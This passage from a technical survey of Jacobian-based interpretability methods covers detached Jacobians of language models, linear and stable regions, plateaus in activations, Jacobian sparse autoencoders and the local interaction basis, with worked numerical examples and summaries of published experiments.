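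Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested a denoising network on a problem with a known optimal solution. They trained it on 100,000 pictures of disks that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. At low noise, the ideal Jacobian has only five non-negligible eigenvalues, one for each way the pictures vary. The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched the five corresponding directions. But the network had other eigenvectors with sizeable eigenvalues, which showed ripples along the edge of the disk and across the background. These made its denoising worse than the optimum. The ripples are real properties of the network but not of the disks.

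This is good evidence that an exact linear map can have meaningful features, but denoising is an unusually favourable case because the input and output are both images and the training objective gives the Jacobian a statistical meaning. Even for denoising, Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local", because a small change to the image switches some units on or off and so changes the matrix.

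### The detached Jacobian of a language model

Multiplying a transformer's ordinary Jacobian by its input does not give its output, partly because of normalization. Normalization divides a vector by its size, so scaling the vector up or down does not change the result. The ordinary Jacobian of this step times the vector is therefore zero.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gets around this by differentiating a modified version of the computation. He writes each non-linear operation as A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input. He then holds A(x) at its value for the actual prompt and differentiates only the remaining x. This means freezing three things:

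- The normalization factor. The operation becomes division by a constant.
- The gate of the activation function. The Swish function, for example, is z × sigmoid(βz), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Golden freezes the sigmoid. With β = 1 and z = 1, the frozen slope is 0.731, which reproduces Swish(1) = 0.731. The true slope is 0.928.
- The attention weights. Attention gives each position a weighted sum of value vectors, which are linear functions of the normalized activations at the positions it draws on. With the weights frozen, the sum is linear too.

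The model's linear layers must also have no biases, which is the case for many open-weight models. Automatic differentiation then yields the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix for each input token. If x1, …, xk are the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt and y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token, then

y = J1 x1 + J2 x2 + … + Jk xk

Each matrix multiplies only one token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole prompt, because the frozen values do.

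Golden tested the formula on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The standard deviation of the error was about a millionth of the output's standard deviation in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian didn't come close to reproducing the output. He demonstrated the method on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In the later journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, he used 64-bit arithmetic on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reported a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

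An error that shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise is rounding error. The formula is an algebraic identity, so only a programming mistake could have made the test fail. The result confirms that the software computes the intended matrix, but it doesn't test any hypothesis about how the model works.

The journal version also corrects the preprint's description of language models as locally linear. It calls them pointwise linear, in contrast to ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. The detached Jacobian is exact only at the prompt for which Golden computed it, while a ReLU network's matrix is exact throughout a region of input space.

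The detached Jacobian has very low rank. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared gains divided by the largest squared gain, which equals 1 when only one gain is non-zero. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

Golden interprets the singular vectors by converting output directions to tokens with the unembedding matrix and matching input directions to the nearest token embeddings. On the bridge prompt, Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Its leading output directions decode to candidates for the next word, such as "most" and "first". Its input directions decode to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to tokens with no clear relation to the prompt. Golden also applies the method to the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B,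 singular vectors from the early layers decode to nothing intelligible. From about layer 25, they decode to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and the predicted word, "only", becomes prominent in later layers.

### Many matrices reproduce the same output

The main problem with the detached Jacobian is that a single input and its output don't determine a unique matrix. In the running example f(x1, x2) = (x1 x2, x1 + x2), we can read the product as x1 passing through a gate set to x2, or as x2 passing through a gate set to x1. At (2, 1), freezing x1 gives a different matrix from freezing x2, but both matrices reproduce the output (2, 3).

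| Matrix | Rows | Result at (2, 1) | Top input direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 frozen | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (0.851, 0.526) |
| x1 frozen | (0, 2) and (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (0.230, 0.973) |
| Rank one, built from the input and output alone | (0.8, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.6) | (2, 3) | (0.894, 0.447) |
| True Jacobian | (1, 2) and (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (0.526, 0.851) |

The top input directions of the two frozen matrices are 45 degrees apart. The true Jacobian gives 4 instead of 2 for the product because doubling both inputs quadruples a product, and for such a function the derivative times the input is twice the output. Keeping the true Jacobian and adding a constant of (−2, 0), as Srinivas and Fleuret do with biases, is equally exact.

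We can add any vector perpendicular to x to any row of the matrix without changing the result at x. For a one-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries, and reproducing the output imposes only 3,072 conditions on them. A ReLU network's map is unique within a region because it has to be right for every input there, and enough inputs pointing in different directions leave only one possible A and b.

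The ambiguity also exists in real language models. The MLPs in Llama 3 multiply Swish(Wx) by Zx, coordinate by coordinate, where W and Z are learned matrices. This equals sigmoid(βWx) × Wx × Zx, which contains a product of two linear functions of x, like x1 x2. Golden freezes Swish(Wx), so the rows of his matrix for this step are rescaled rows of Z. Freezing the sigmoid and Zx instead would give an equally exact matrix whose rows are rescaled rows of W.

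We can compute the rank-one matrix in the table, yxᵀ divided by the squared length of x, for any model from x and y alone. It reproduces the output exactly and has a stable rank of one. Its only output direction is y, which decodes to the predicted tokens, and its only input direction is x, which decodes to the input token. So Golden's findings of a stable rank near one, an output direction that decodes to likely next words and an input direction that decodes to the prompt are not by themselves evidence that the detached Jacobian has captured the model's computation.

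The second and third singular vectors are more informative, since the rank-one matrix has no second or third. For the phrase "The broken", *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports that the second output direction in Qwen 3 includes the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window, all things that can break. It is unclear whether these words would still appear if different parts of the computation were frozen.

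The choice also affects what we can conclude from a row. At (2, 1) with x2 frozen, the row (1, 0) attributes the whole product to x1, even though raising x2 by 0.1 raises the product by 0.2. The detached Jacobian divides the output among the inputs, while the ordinary Jacobian measures how sensitive the output is to each input, so a direction can be important for one purpose but not the other.

### What the frozen parts contain

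Freezing also removes the computation that selects the map. If an attention head copies a name from earlier in the prompt, the detached Jacobian shows that the name contributed to the output. It doesn't show why the head attended to that name rather than another word, because freezing treats the attention weights as constants.

This omission may be large. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (Satkiewicz, 2025) cites work by Lakshminarayanan and Singh, who argue from experiments with specially built gated networks that almost everything a ReLU network learns is in its gates. If that is right, a matrix computed with the gates fixed reflects what a learned rule produced for one input but leaves out the rule itself.

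Comparing matrices from different inputs can recover some of the rule. Golden and colleagues describe bias-free networks trained on simulated genetic data, where they knew the true effect of each gene variant and each interacting pair. Averaging the Jacobian over the test data gave accurate estimates of the variants' separate effects. To find the interactions, the researchers had to average the Jacobian over the possible combinations of variants at pairs of positions in the genome. These networks used ReLUs or a similar activation function, for which freezing the gates gives the true derivative, so the experiment is evidence for the ReLU version of the method but not for the detached Jacobian.

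### Whether gates and attention weights are the natural parts to freeze

The detached Jacobian's choice of what to freeze can be defended. Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so they determine how much of each value vector gets through, while the value vectors supply the content. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had already held attention patterns fixed to study small transformers without MLPs, and Golden presents his method as an extension of theirs. When the input to a plain Swish unit is strongly positive or strongly negative, the sigmoid is nearly flat, so the frozen slope is close to the true one, as in a ReLU. This defense is fairly convincing for attention and plain Swish units, but weaker for a product such as Swish(Wx) × Zx, where the true derivative has a term for each factor even when the gate is fully open.

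The most direct evidence for the reply is a small steering experiment in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. Golden computed the detached Jacobian from the input to a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate". He multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, blended the result with that prompt's own activation at the same layer, and let the model continue. Qwen 3 8B completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B described a trail in the Grand Canyon named after the bridge, and Gemma 3 12B described the bridge as a Broadway show.

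Golden takes this as validation that the matrix captures real semantic content, but he calls the results a pilot and gives one example per model. The experiment also provides little evidence about what to freeze. A matrix with a stable rank near one turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output vector, so applying it is close to adding a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector to the activation, a well-known way to steer a model. If a rank-one matrix reproduces y, its output direction must be y, whatever we froze to obtain it. A better test would compare matrices from several freezing choices on the same prompts, with the fixed vector as a baseline.

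Satkiewicz argues that hard gates may be the wrong ones to freeze, even in a ReLU network. Where two linear regions meet, their maps must agree on the output, but their gradients can differ in directions perpendicular to the input. Ordinary training does little to make those directions meaningful, and he suspects this is why the gradients of image classifiers look like noise. He therefore runs the network as usual but, when computing the gradient, replaces each unit's on-or-off gate with sigmoid(z/0.3), where z is the unit's incoming value. Units that are barely on or barely off then count for about half. He calls the resulting vectors excitation pullbacks.

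In three standard image classifiers (ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121), excitation pullbacks showed recognizable features of the target class where ordinary gradients did not, and the pictures looked similar over a range of softer and harder gates. But an excitation pullback times the input no longer equals the network's output. Satkiewicz argues that the pullbacks may still be faithful to the network's decisions, because he hypothesizes that the important paths through the network settle early in training. His evidence is how the pictures look, and softer gates could make a picture cleaner without making it a more accurate account of what the network computes.

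## How far from an input the linear map can be trusted

A Jacobian describes infinitesimal changes, but researchers care about finite ones, such as replacing a word in a prompt or steering a model by adding a vector to its activations. A direction computed from the Jacobian is useful as a feature only if the linear map is still roughly right for changes of that size. Golden suggests in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* that this matters less for the inputs of a language model, because they are always embeddings from a fixed list of tokens. This reasoning doesn't apply to the activations inside the model, which steering can move anywhere.

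### Smooth maps

For a smooth map, the error depends on how quickly the slope changes. Suppose that as the input moves from x to x + d in a straight line at speed one, the second derivative of the output never has a length greater than M. Then

|f(x + d) − f(x) − J(x)d| ≤ ½ M |d|²

where the bars denote length. For the product x1 x2 in the running example, the linear map's error for a step (d1, d2) is exactly d1 d2. It was 0.01 for the earlier step of (0.1, 0.1), and it is 1 for the step (1, 1). Along this diagonal M is 1, and the bound gives the same two numbers. If only one input changes, the error is zero however long the step is.

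The same error matters more where the gain is small. At (2, 1), a step of length one along the top input direction gives an error of 0.447, which is 17% of the predicted change. A step of the same length along the other input direction, (−0.851, 0.526), gives an equally large error, but it is 117% of the predicted change. The linear map even gets the sign of the change in the product wrong for this second step, predicting a rise of 0.20 when the product falls by 0.25. A small gain is therefore weak evidence that a direction doesn't matter at realistic step sizes.

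Nobody has a useful value of M for a language model, so in practice researchers have to measure the error rather than calculate a bound on it. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) derives such a bound for the log-probability of an answer when one residual-stream vector changes. The paper assumes smoothness only to state the bound, and its method uses only first derivatives.

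### Linear regions of ReLU networks

A ReLU network's linear map is exact throughout the linear region that contains x, so we need the distance from x to the region's nearest boundary. A first-layer unit with weights w, bias b and incoming value z = w·x + b switches on or off at the flat surface where z = 0, which is |z| / |w| away from x. If the network has only one layer of ReLUs, the smallest of these distances across all units is the distance to the nearest boundary.

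In the function g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) from the previous section, both units have an incoming value of 1 at (2, 1). Their weight vectors, (1, −1) and (0, 1), have lengths 1.414 and 1, so their boundaries are 0.707 and 1 away. The linear map fails beyond the nearer boundary, which is closest at (1.5, 1.5). At (1, 2), for example, the map from (2, 1) predicts 1, but g equals 2. The region can extend much further in other directions, and raising x1 never leaves it.

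In deeper layers, a unit's incoming value depends on x through the earlier units, but within the region this dependence is still affine. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, prove that the distance to the nearest boundary is the minimum, over all units, of

|z| / |∇z|

where ∇z is the gradient of the unit's incoming value with respect to the network's input.

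This distance is very small in trained networks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured it at 10,000 points in fully connected networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For a network with 192 units, that is about 0.002 to 0.008. The distance rose quickly at the start of training and then fell more slowly. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same pattern. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that networks learn general patterns first and later fit individual examples, which would need smaller regions.

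Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train networks to have larger regions. Maximizing the minimum distance directly is difficult, so they add a penalty for each unit to the usual training loss:

|∇z|² + C max(0, 1 − |z|)

The first term makes the unit's incoming value change slowly as the input moves, and the second pushes that value away from zero, where the unit would switch. C sets the balance between them.

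| MNIST network | Test accuracy | Median distance to boundary | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| Penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| Penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median distance therefore grew about 15-fold with no visible loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. But even in the last network, most test images were alone in their regions, so the exact map at one image rarely applied to another. Some regions with several images mixed similar-looking digits such as 1 and 7, which suggests that the network had become less able to distinguish them.

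The benefit was much smaller in a larger network. The distances took too much computation to calculate for an 18-layer image classifier trained on photographs from 256 categories, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed within a small neighbourhood of each image. The penalty reduced the median change by only about 6%, though it didn't lower accuracy. Like the penalties on image generators, it doesn't help with a network that is already trained.

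The distance to the nearest boundary also underestimates how far the Jacobian can be trusted. Crossing one boundary switches one unit, possibly out of thousands, so the Jacobian may barely change. A linear map can therefore be a good approximation well outside the region where it is exact.

### Stable regions in the residual stream

Most current language models use smooth activation functions, so they don't have linear regions in the strict sense. Experiments on their residual streams have found larger regions where the output barely changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, expected real activations to resist small perturbations. They reasoned that a model in superposition, which computes with more features than it has dimensions, has to suppress the resulting interference, and that a mechanism for doing so would also suppress other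 small disturbances.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's and measured how far the final residual stream moved from its original value. They took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.

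Janiak and colleagues moved an activation in Qwen2-0.5B gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another. When the prompts were dissimilar, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When the prompts were similar, such as a sentence ending in "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which they interpret as a sign that both activations lie in the same stable region.

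They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In untrained models the output changed almost linearly, so training creates the stable regions. Stable regions are also much larger than linear regions. Along a path that crossed one stable-region boundary, hundreds or thousands of gates typically changed sign, which is the nearest equivalent in these models to ReLU units switching on or off.

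Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when they rotated the activation without changing its length. They note that plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement, so a Jacobian that spans most of a model is more susceptible to the problem than the Jacobian of one layer.

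In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), accuracy also had a threshold, with every model answering simple questions perfectly until the perturbation of its activations passed a certain strength. This is weaker evidence for plateaus, because answers to easy questions can stay correct while the activations change steadily.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured the derivative along such paths. They rotated activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models through a full circle, passed every point through a few layers, and recorded how fast the output moved. By the chain rule, this speed is the length of the vector you get by multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of travel. It was low near real activations and peaked about 90 degrees away. On a circle through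 two real activations, each lay in its own low-speed basin, with a barrier of high speed between them. Pairs of synthetic activations with similar statistics mostly shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The speed at the activation alone did not distinguish them, so you can't tell from the Jacobian at a single point whether there is a barrier nearby.

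### Why the Jacobian understates some directions

On a plateau, the slope is small in every direction, including those that would change the output completely if the activation moved far enough. Suppose that moving a distance t along one direction produces the output

h(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(t − 1)))

which stays near 0, rises sharply around t = 1 and then stays near 1. At t = 0 its slope is 0.00045. For a step of 2, the linear map predicts a change of 0.0009, but the output changes by almost exactly 1. Now suppose that a second direction produces the output 0.1t. Its gain is about 220 times higher, so the singular value decomposition ranks it far above the first. Yet for a step of 2 it changes the output by only 0.2, a fifth as much. Near the threshold the error goes the other way. At t = 1 the slope is 2.5, so the linear map predicts a change of 2.5 for a step of 1, when the output can only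 rise by 0.5.

Refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct appears to be a real case. Finlayson and colleagues took a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and, for many activations, found two basins along it, one for complying and one for refusing. The activations of an ordinary answer lay in the compliance basin, where small steps have little effect. When the researchers moved the activation at the first token of the answer into the refusal basin, the model refused a harmless request.

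They also tested whether basins help with steering from English to Chinese. For each activation, they chose the length of the steering vector so that the steered activation would land at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. They predicted this point from the shape of the basins rather than by tuning. On web text, the share of next tokens in Chinese rose from 74.8%, with the best fixed length, to 77.9%. On Wikipedia, the gain was about one percentage point. Both gains are modest but statistically significant. However, many of the basin measurements come from activations computed without their preceding context, so it is less clear how the basins look during normal use.

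Plateaus don't remove all the information about direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built candidate feature directions by averaging differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". At every angle they tested in Gemma-2-9B, the directions for gender and wealth changed the output more than random directions did for at least 63% of the prompts.

Their main experiment asked how the model responds to mixtures of two such directions. They modelled the response to a step v as a function of

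w1 |f1·v|^p + w2 |f2·v|^p

where f1 and f2 are the two directions and w1 and w2 are their sensitivities. To first order, the squared change in the output is vᵀJᵀJv, a quadratic form, which corresponds to p = 2. A larger p means that the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them. Random directions and principal components gave p close to 2, but the candidate features gave about 2.3, with similar results in six models.

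A p above 2 would remove the limit noted earlier, that singular vectors can't single out more features than the space has dimensions. But the effect is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone to leave the plateau. The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary also gave a p above 2, though a smaller one. But in the earlier *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), these directions affected the output more than a random baseline for some autoencoders and less for others.

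### Linearity between dictionary features

The evidence is more favourable for a single MLP layer when the inputs and outputs are dictionary features. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output. They studied the function that converts the active input features back into an activation, passes it through the MLP and reads off the output features. A training penalty pushed the entries of this function's Jacobian toward zero, so that each output feature would depend on few input features.

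An output feature could still depend strongly on an input feature over larger changes even if their Jacobian entry is near zero, so they checked whether the function is close to linear. They varied one input feature over the range of values it takes in practice, held all the others fixed, and plotted one output feature against the varied input. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were linear, 10% were zero up to a threshold and linear beyond it, and 2% had some other shape.

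They also subtracted 1 from an input feature, a large change given that the median value was 2.5, and compared the resulting change in the output feature with the Jacobian's prediction. In a middle layer of Pythia-410m, the two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs of features. Most of the failures were examples of the plateau problem, where the Jacobian entry was near zero but the output changed a lot. In these cases the input feature was just above a threshold, and subtracting 1 took the output feature to zero.

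Some of the agreement is probably easy to achieve because the training penalty pushes most Jacobian entries toward zero, and a pair counts as a match when the predicted and actual changes are both close to zero. The penalty also makes the function more linear than it is with ordinary sparse autoencoders, so these percentages don't describe MLPs in general.

A more serious limitation is that the test changes only one feature at a time. The product x1 x2 would pass because it is exactly linear in each input when the other is fixed. Yet the linear map is wrong by 1 when both inputs rise by 1. This kind of error is more likely in most recent language models, whose MLPs contain explicit products, than in the Pythia models that Farnik and colleagues studied, which have an older type of MLP without them. Testing pairs of features together would show how common the error is.

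Other researchers have fitted one linear map to a layer's behaviour over a whole dataset, which is a stricter test than comparing slopes near one input. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that individual MLPs in the middle layers of a transformer are nearly linear by this test. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) finds that linear maps explain about 95% of the variance in the output of each GPT-2 block (an attention part plus an MLP). In Mistral 7B the figure ranges from 17% in the first block to 93% in the last. Near-linearity in each layer doesn't guarantee near-linearity across many layers. Replacing only Mistral's last block with a linear map damaged its predictions a little, but replacing five blocks in sequence damaged them a lot, because each replacement changed the activations that the next linear map received.

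### Checking the range in practice

The simplest check is to take steps of several sizes and compare the change the linear map predicts with the actual change. The table shows this comparison for the product x1 x2, starting from (2, 1).

| Step | Predicted change | Actual change | Error as a share of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 3% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 14% |
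| (1, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 | 25% |
| (0.1, −0.1) | −0.10 | −0.11 | 9% |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.50 | −0.75 | 33% |
| (1, −1) | −1.00 | −2.00 | 50% |

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) applies this check to the Jacobians of transformer layers, perturbing the input by α times a reference vector for α between −0.5 and 0.5. Over 46 randomly chosen Jacobians, the error was around 5% when α was between −0.1 and 0.1. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses a separate linear map for each layer and tracks the error through successive layers during steering. In ten runs, the error stayed within the paper's theoretical bound.

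The largest steps should be as large as the changes the feature is meant to describe, such as the distance between the activations of two real prompts or the length of a steering vector. A check that uses only small steps can give excellent results on a plateau and miss the threshold. Very small steps are also unreliable because of rounding. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that under microscopic perturbations in 32-bit arithmetic, a model's output stays constant for most steps and occasionally jumps, so the ratio of output change to step size is usually zero and sometimes enormous.

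If the check fails, a researcher can average the Jacobian along the path instead of computing it only at the start. For a smooth map,

f(x + d) − f(x) = (average of J(x + td) for t from 0 to 1) × d

This equation is exact for a step of any size. From (2, 1) to (3, 2), the first row of the example's Jacobian changes steadily from (1, 2) to (2, 3), averaging (1.5, 2.5). Multiplying this average by the step (1, 1) gives 4, the true change in the product. For the plateau function h, the average slope between t = 0 and t = 2 is almost exactly 0.5, so it includes the jump that the slope at t = 0 does not reflect. Integrated gradients, a common method for attributing a network's output to its inputs, uses the same average for a single output.

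The average is computed from a finite number of points, and widely spaced points can miss a sharp jump. To check whether there are enough points, one can multiply the average by d and compare the result with the actual change. The averaged matrix also depends on the whole path rather than on one input, so a different endpoint generally gives different singular vectors. A straight path between two activations may pass through points that the model never produces on real text. Slopes of opposite sign along the path also cancel, so a direction with a strong effect in the middle of the path can have an average gain of zero.

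## Features defined by what later layers read

A Jacobian taken at one input, or averaged along one path, describes only that input or path. To get one set of directions for a whole layer, researchers can instead ask how strongly the later layers respond to each direction over a dataset. They often say that later layers "read" a direction if moving the activation along it changes the later computation. On this definition, a direction v of length one is a feature to the degree that later layers read it. At an input x, the squared size of the response is |J(x)v|², and its average over the data is

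average of |J(x)v|² = vᵀMv, where M = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

M is the gradient second-moment matrix. Many papers call it the average gradient outer product, because for a network with a single output, J(x)ᵀJ(x) is the outer product of the gradient with itself. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is the average squared response along its eigenvector. These eigenvectors are also the right singular vectors of the matrix formed by stacking the Jacobians of all the inputs. Khrulkov and Oseledets stacked the Jacobians of 64 images in this way, but used norms other than the Euclidean norm to compute the singular vectors.

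In the running example f(x1, x2) = (x1 x2, x1 + x2), suppose x1 and x2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix J(x)ᵀJ(x) has rows (x2² + 1, x1 x2 + 1) and (x1 x2 + 1, x1² + 1). The squares average to 1 and the product x1 x2 averages to 0, so M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 3 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) had different top directions, but M gives one ranking of directions for all the data.

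*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains what the entries of M mean. A diagonal entry is the average squared response to one coordinate, which is 2 for each input in the example. An off-diagonal entry measures how similar the responses to two coordinates are. It is 1 in the example because raising either x1 or x2 raises the sum.

Squaring before averaging prevents cancellation. The product's row of the Jacobian, (x2, x1), averages to zero, but it adds 1 to each diagonal entry of M.

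M still depends on the data. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues become 3.9 and 0.1. The second is small because inputs at which f responds strongly to the difference x1 − x2 have become rare, even though f itself is unchanged.

Calculating J(x)ᵀJ(x) in full for every input of a large model would take too long. A faster method is to draw a random vector u with entries of +1 and −1, run it backward through the network to get J(x)ᵀu, and average the outer product of the result with itself. The average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix, so the estimate approaches M as the number of samples grows.

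### Unread directions

If vᵀMv is zero, every term in the average is zero, because squares cannot be negative. To first order, later layers then do not respond to v at any input in the dataset. This can happen even when the activations vary a lot along v. Suppose we add a third input to the example, x3, which has a variance of 100 and which f does not depend on. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance, so it puts x3 first, but the row and column for x3 in M are zero.

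A direction that is unread on one dataset may matter on another. Suppose one output of f also included ReLU(x3 − 50). Since 50 is five standard deviations from the mean, this unit would be off for nearly every input, and M would still show x3 as unread, though an unusual input could switch the unit on. M can also understate the importance of a direction when f is locally flat and changes only after a larger move in that direction.

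### The local interaction basis

The local interaction basis of Bushnaq and colleagues uses M to choose new coordinates for each layer of a network. It starts from the last layer, where it only centres the activations and rotates them onto their principal components. It then works backward, applying four steps to each earlier layer:

1. Centre the activations over the dataset, find their principal components, and drop directions with almost no variance.
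2. Rescale the remaining directions so that each has a variance of one.
3. Compute the Jacobian from these coordinates to the features already found in the next layer, for every data point. Stack these Jacobians, rotate the coordinates to match the right singular vectors, and drop directions with singular values near zero.
4. Multiply each coordinate by its singular value, so that directions with more influence on the next layer get larger values.

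The directions from step 3 are the eigenvectors of M in the rescaled coordinates. The weights from step 4 make features that strongly affect later layers larger, so those features count for more when the method reaches the previous layer.

In the example, x1 and x2 already have variance one and are uncorrelated, so the first two steps change nothing. The last two give the features 1.22(x1 + x2) and 0.71(x1 − x2). In the original coordinates, both outputs depend on both inputs, which makes four connections. In the new coordinates there are three. The sum depends only on the first feature, while the product still depends on both, since

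x1 x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²) / 4

Bushnaq and colleagues hoped for this kind of sparsity on a larger scale, but they have not proved that their basis always gives the fewest connections.

The rationale comes from Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many settings of a network's parameters implement the same function. For example, two of the matrices in an attention head affect the model only through their product, so infinitely many pairs are equivalent. A description that depends on which pair training found contains irrelevant detail. They therefore look for a description that stays the same under any parameter change that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

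To see which changes these are, let a(x) be the activation that a weight matrix W multiplies, and let J(x) be the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to Wa(x). Adding a small matrix E to W changes the output, to first order, by

J(x) E a(x)

Adding a small matrix E to a weight matrix W has no first-order effect on the output anywhere in the dataset if E acts only on directions that the activations never occupy, or if it adds only to directions that later layers do not read. Suppose W has 100 rows and 100 columns, the activations occupy 50 dimensions and the later layers read 40. Of the 10,000 independent ways to change W, only 40 × 50 = 2,000 can affect the output to first order. The local interaction basis drops both kinds of irrelevant direction, but it does not remove another redundancy, in which several ReLUs are on for exactly the same inputs.

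This is a good reason to drop directions, but it is less helpful for choosing axes among those that remain. It also requires a cutoff for "near zero", because trained networks contain noise. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues describe choosing a cutoff for differences in behaviour as an open problem. They suggest one about as large as the variation between networks that learn the same task from different random starts.

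### Tests of the local interaction basis

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their basis with PCA in four kinds of network. They drew a graph of the features, used integrated gradients to measure the strength of the connections between layers, and removed as many weak connections as they could without much loss of performance.

They first trained five small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so the researchers knew what good features should look like. At the middle layer, PCA gave about 14 features across the five networks that seemed irrelevant to later computation, and the local interaction basis gave 3. The local interaction basis needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. It was not clearly better at isolating single waves. In four of the networks,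 the two methods found nearly the same number of features that mostly followed a single wave. In the fifth, the local interaction basis found 13 and PCA found 5.

The results were better for small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, though these networks were only 46.6% to 48.4% accurate. The new basis always needed fewer connections than PCA, and 25 between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. It also isolated one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. As a classifier, the direction in the final layer scored 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

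The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along that direction. To find out whether the rest was noise or served a second function, the researchers replaced each input's value along the direction with the average for its correct label. Accuracy on the ten categories rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some rise was likely because the change gave the network part of the answer, but the result confirms that later layers use this direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

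The method helped little with language models. In GPT-2 small, the token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four features, but PCA found very similar features. Most of the other features had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but it also responded to text that did not fit this description. The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either the new basis or the PCA basis before the model's loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. They found no evidence of separate modules in the graph of connections.

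They suggest this happened because the method assumes there are no more features than dimensions, which is false if the model uses superposition. The amount of data may also have mattered. They computed GPT-2's Jacobians on 500 sequences of text, but used 50,000 for a much smaller model, TinyStories-1M, on which the basis did better. They did not repeat the test on GPT-2 with more data because they judged that even a similar improvement would not make its graph understandable. The experiment does not show that superposition is the cause, since an eigendecomposition would also mix features that are fewer than the dimensions but not perpendicular after rescaling.

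### The neural feature ansatz

M describes which directions matter to the later computation. The weights of the next layer determine which directions it amplifies, since the squared length of Wv is vᵀWᵀWv. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes these two matrices proportional. Their claim, the neural feature ansatz, now usually takes the form

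WᵀW ∝ M^α

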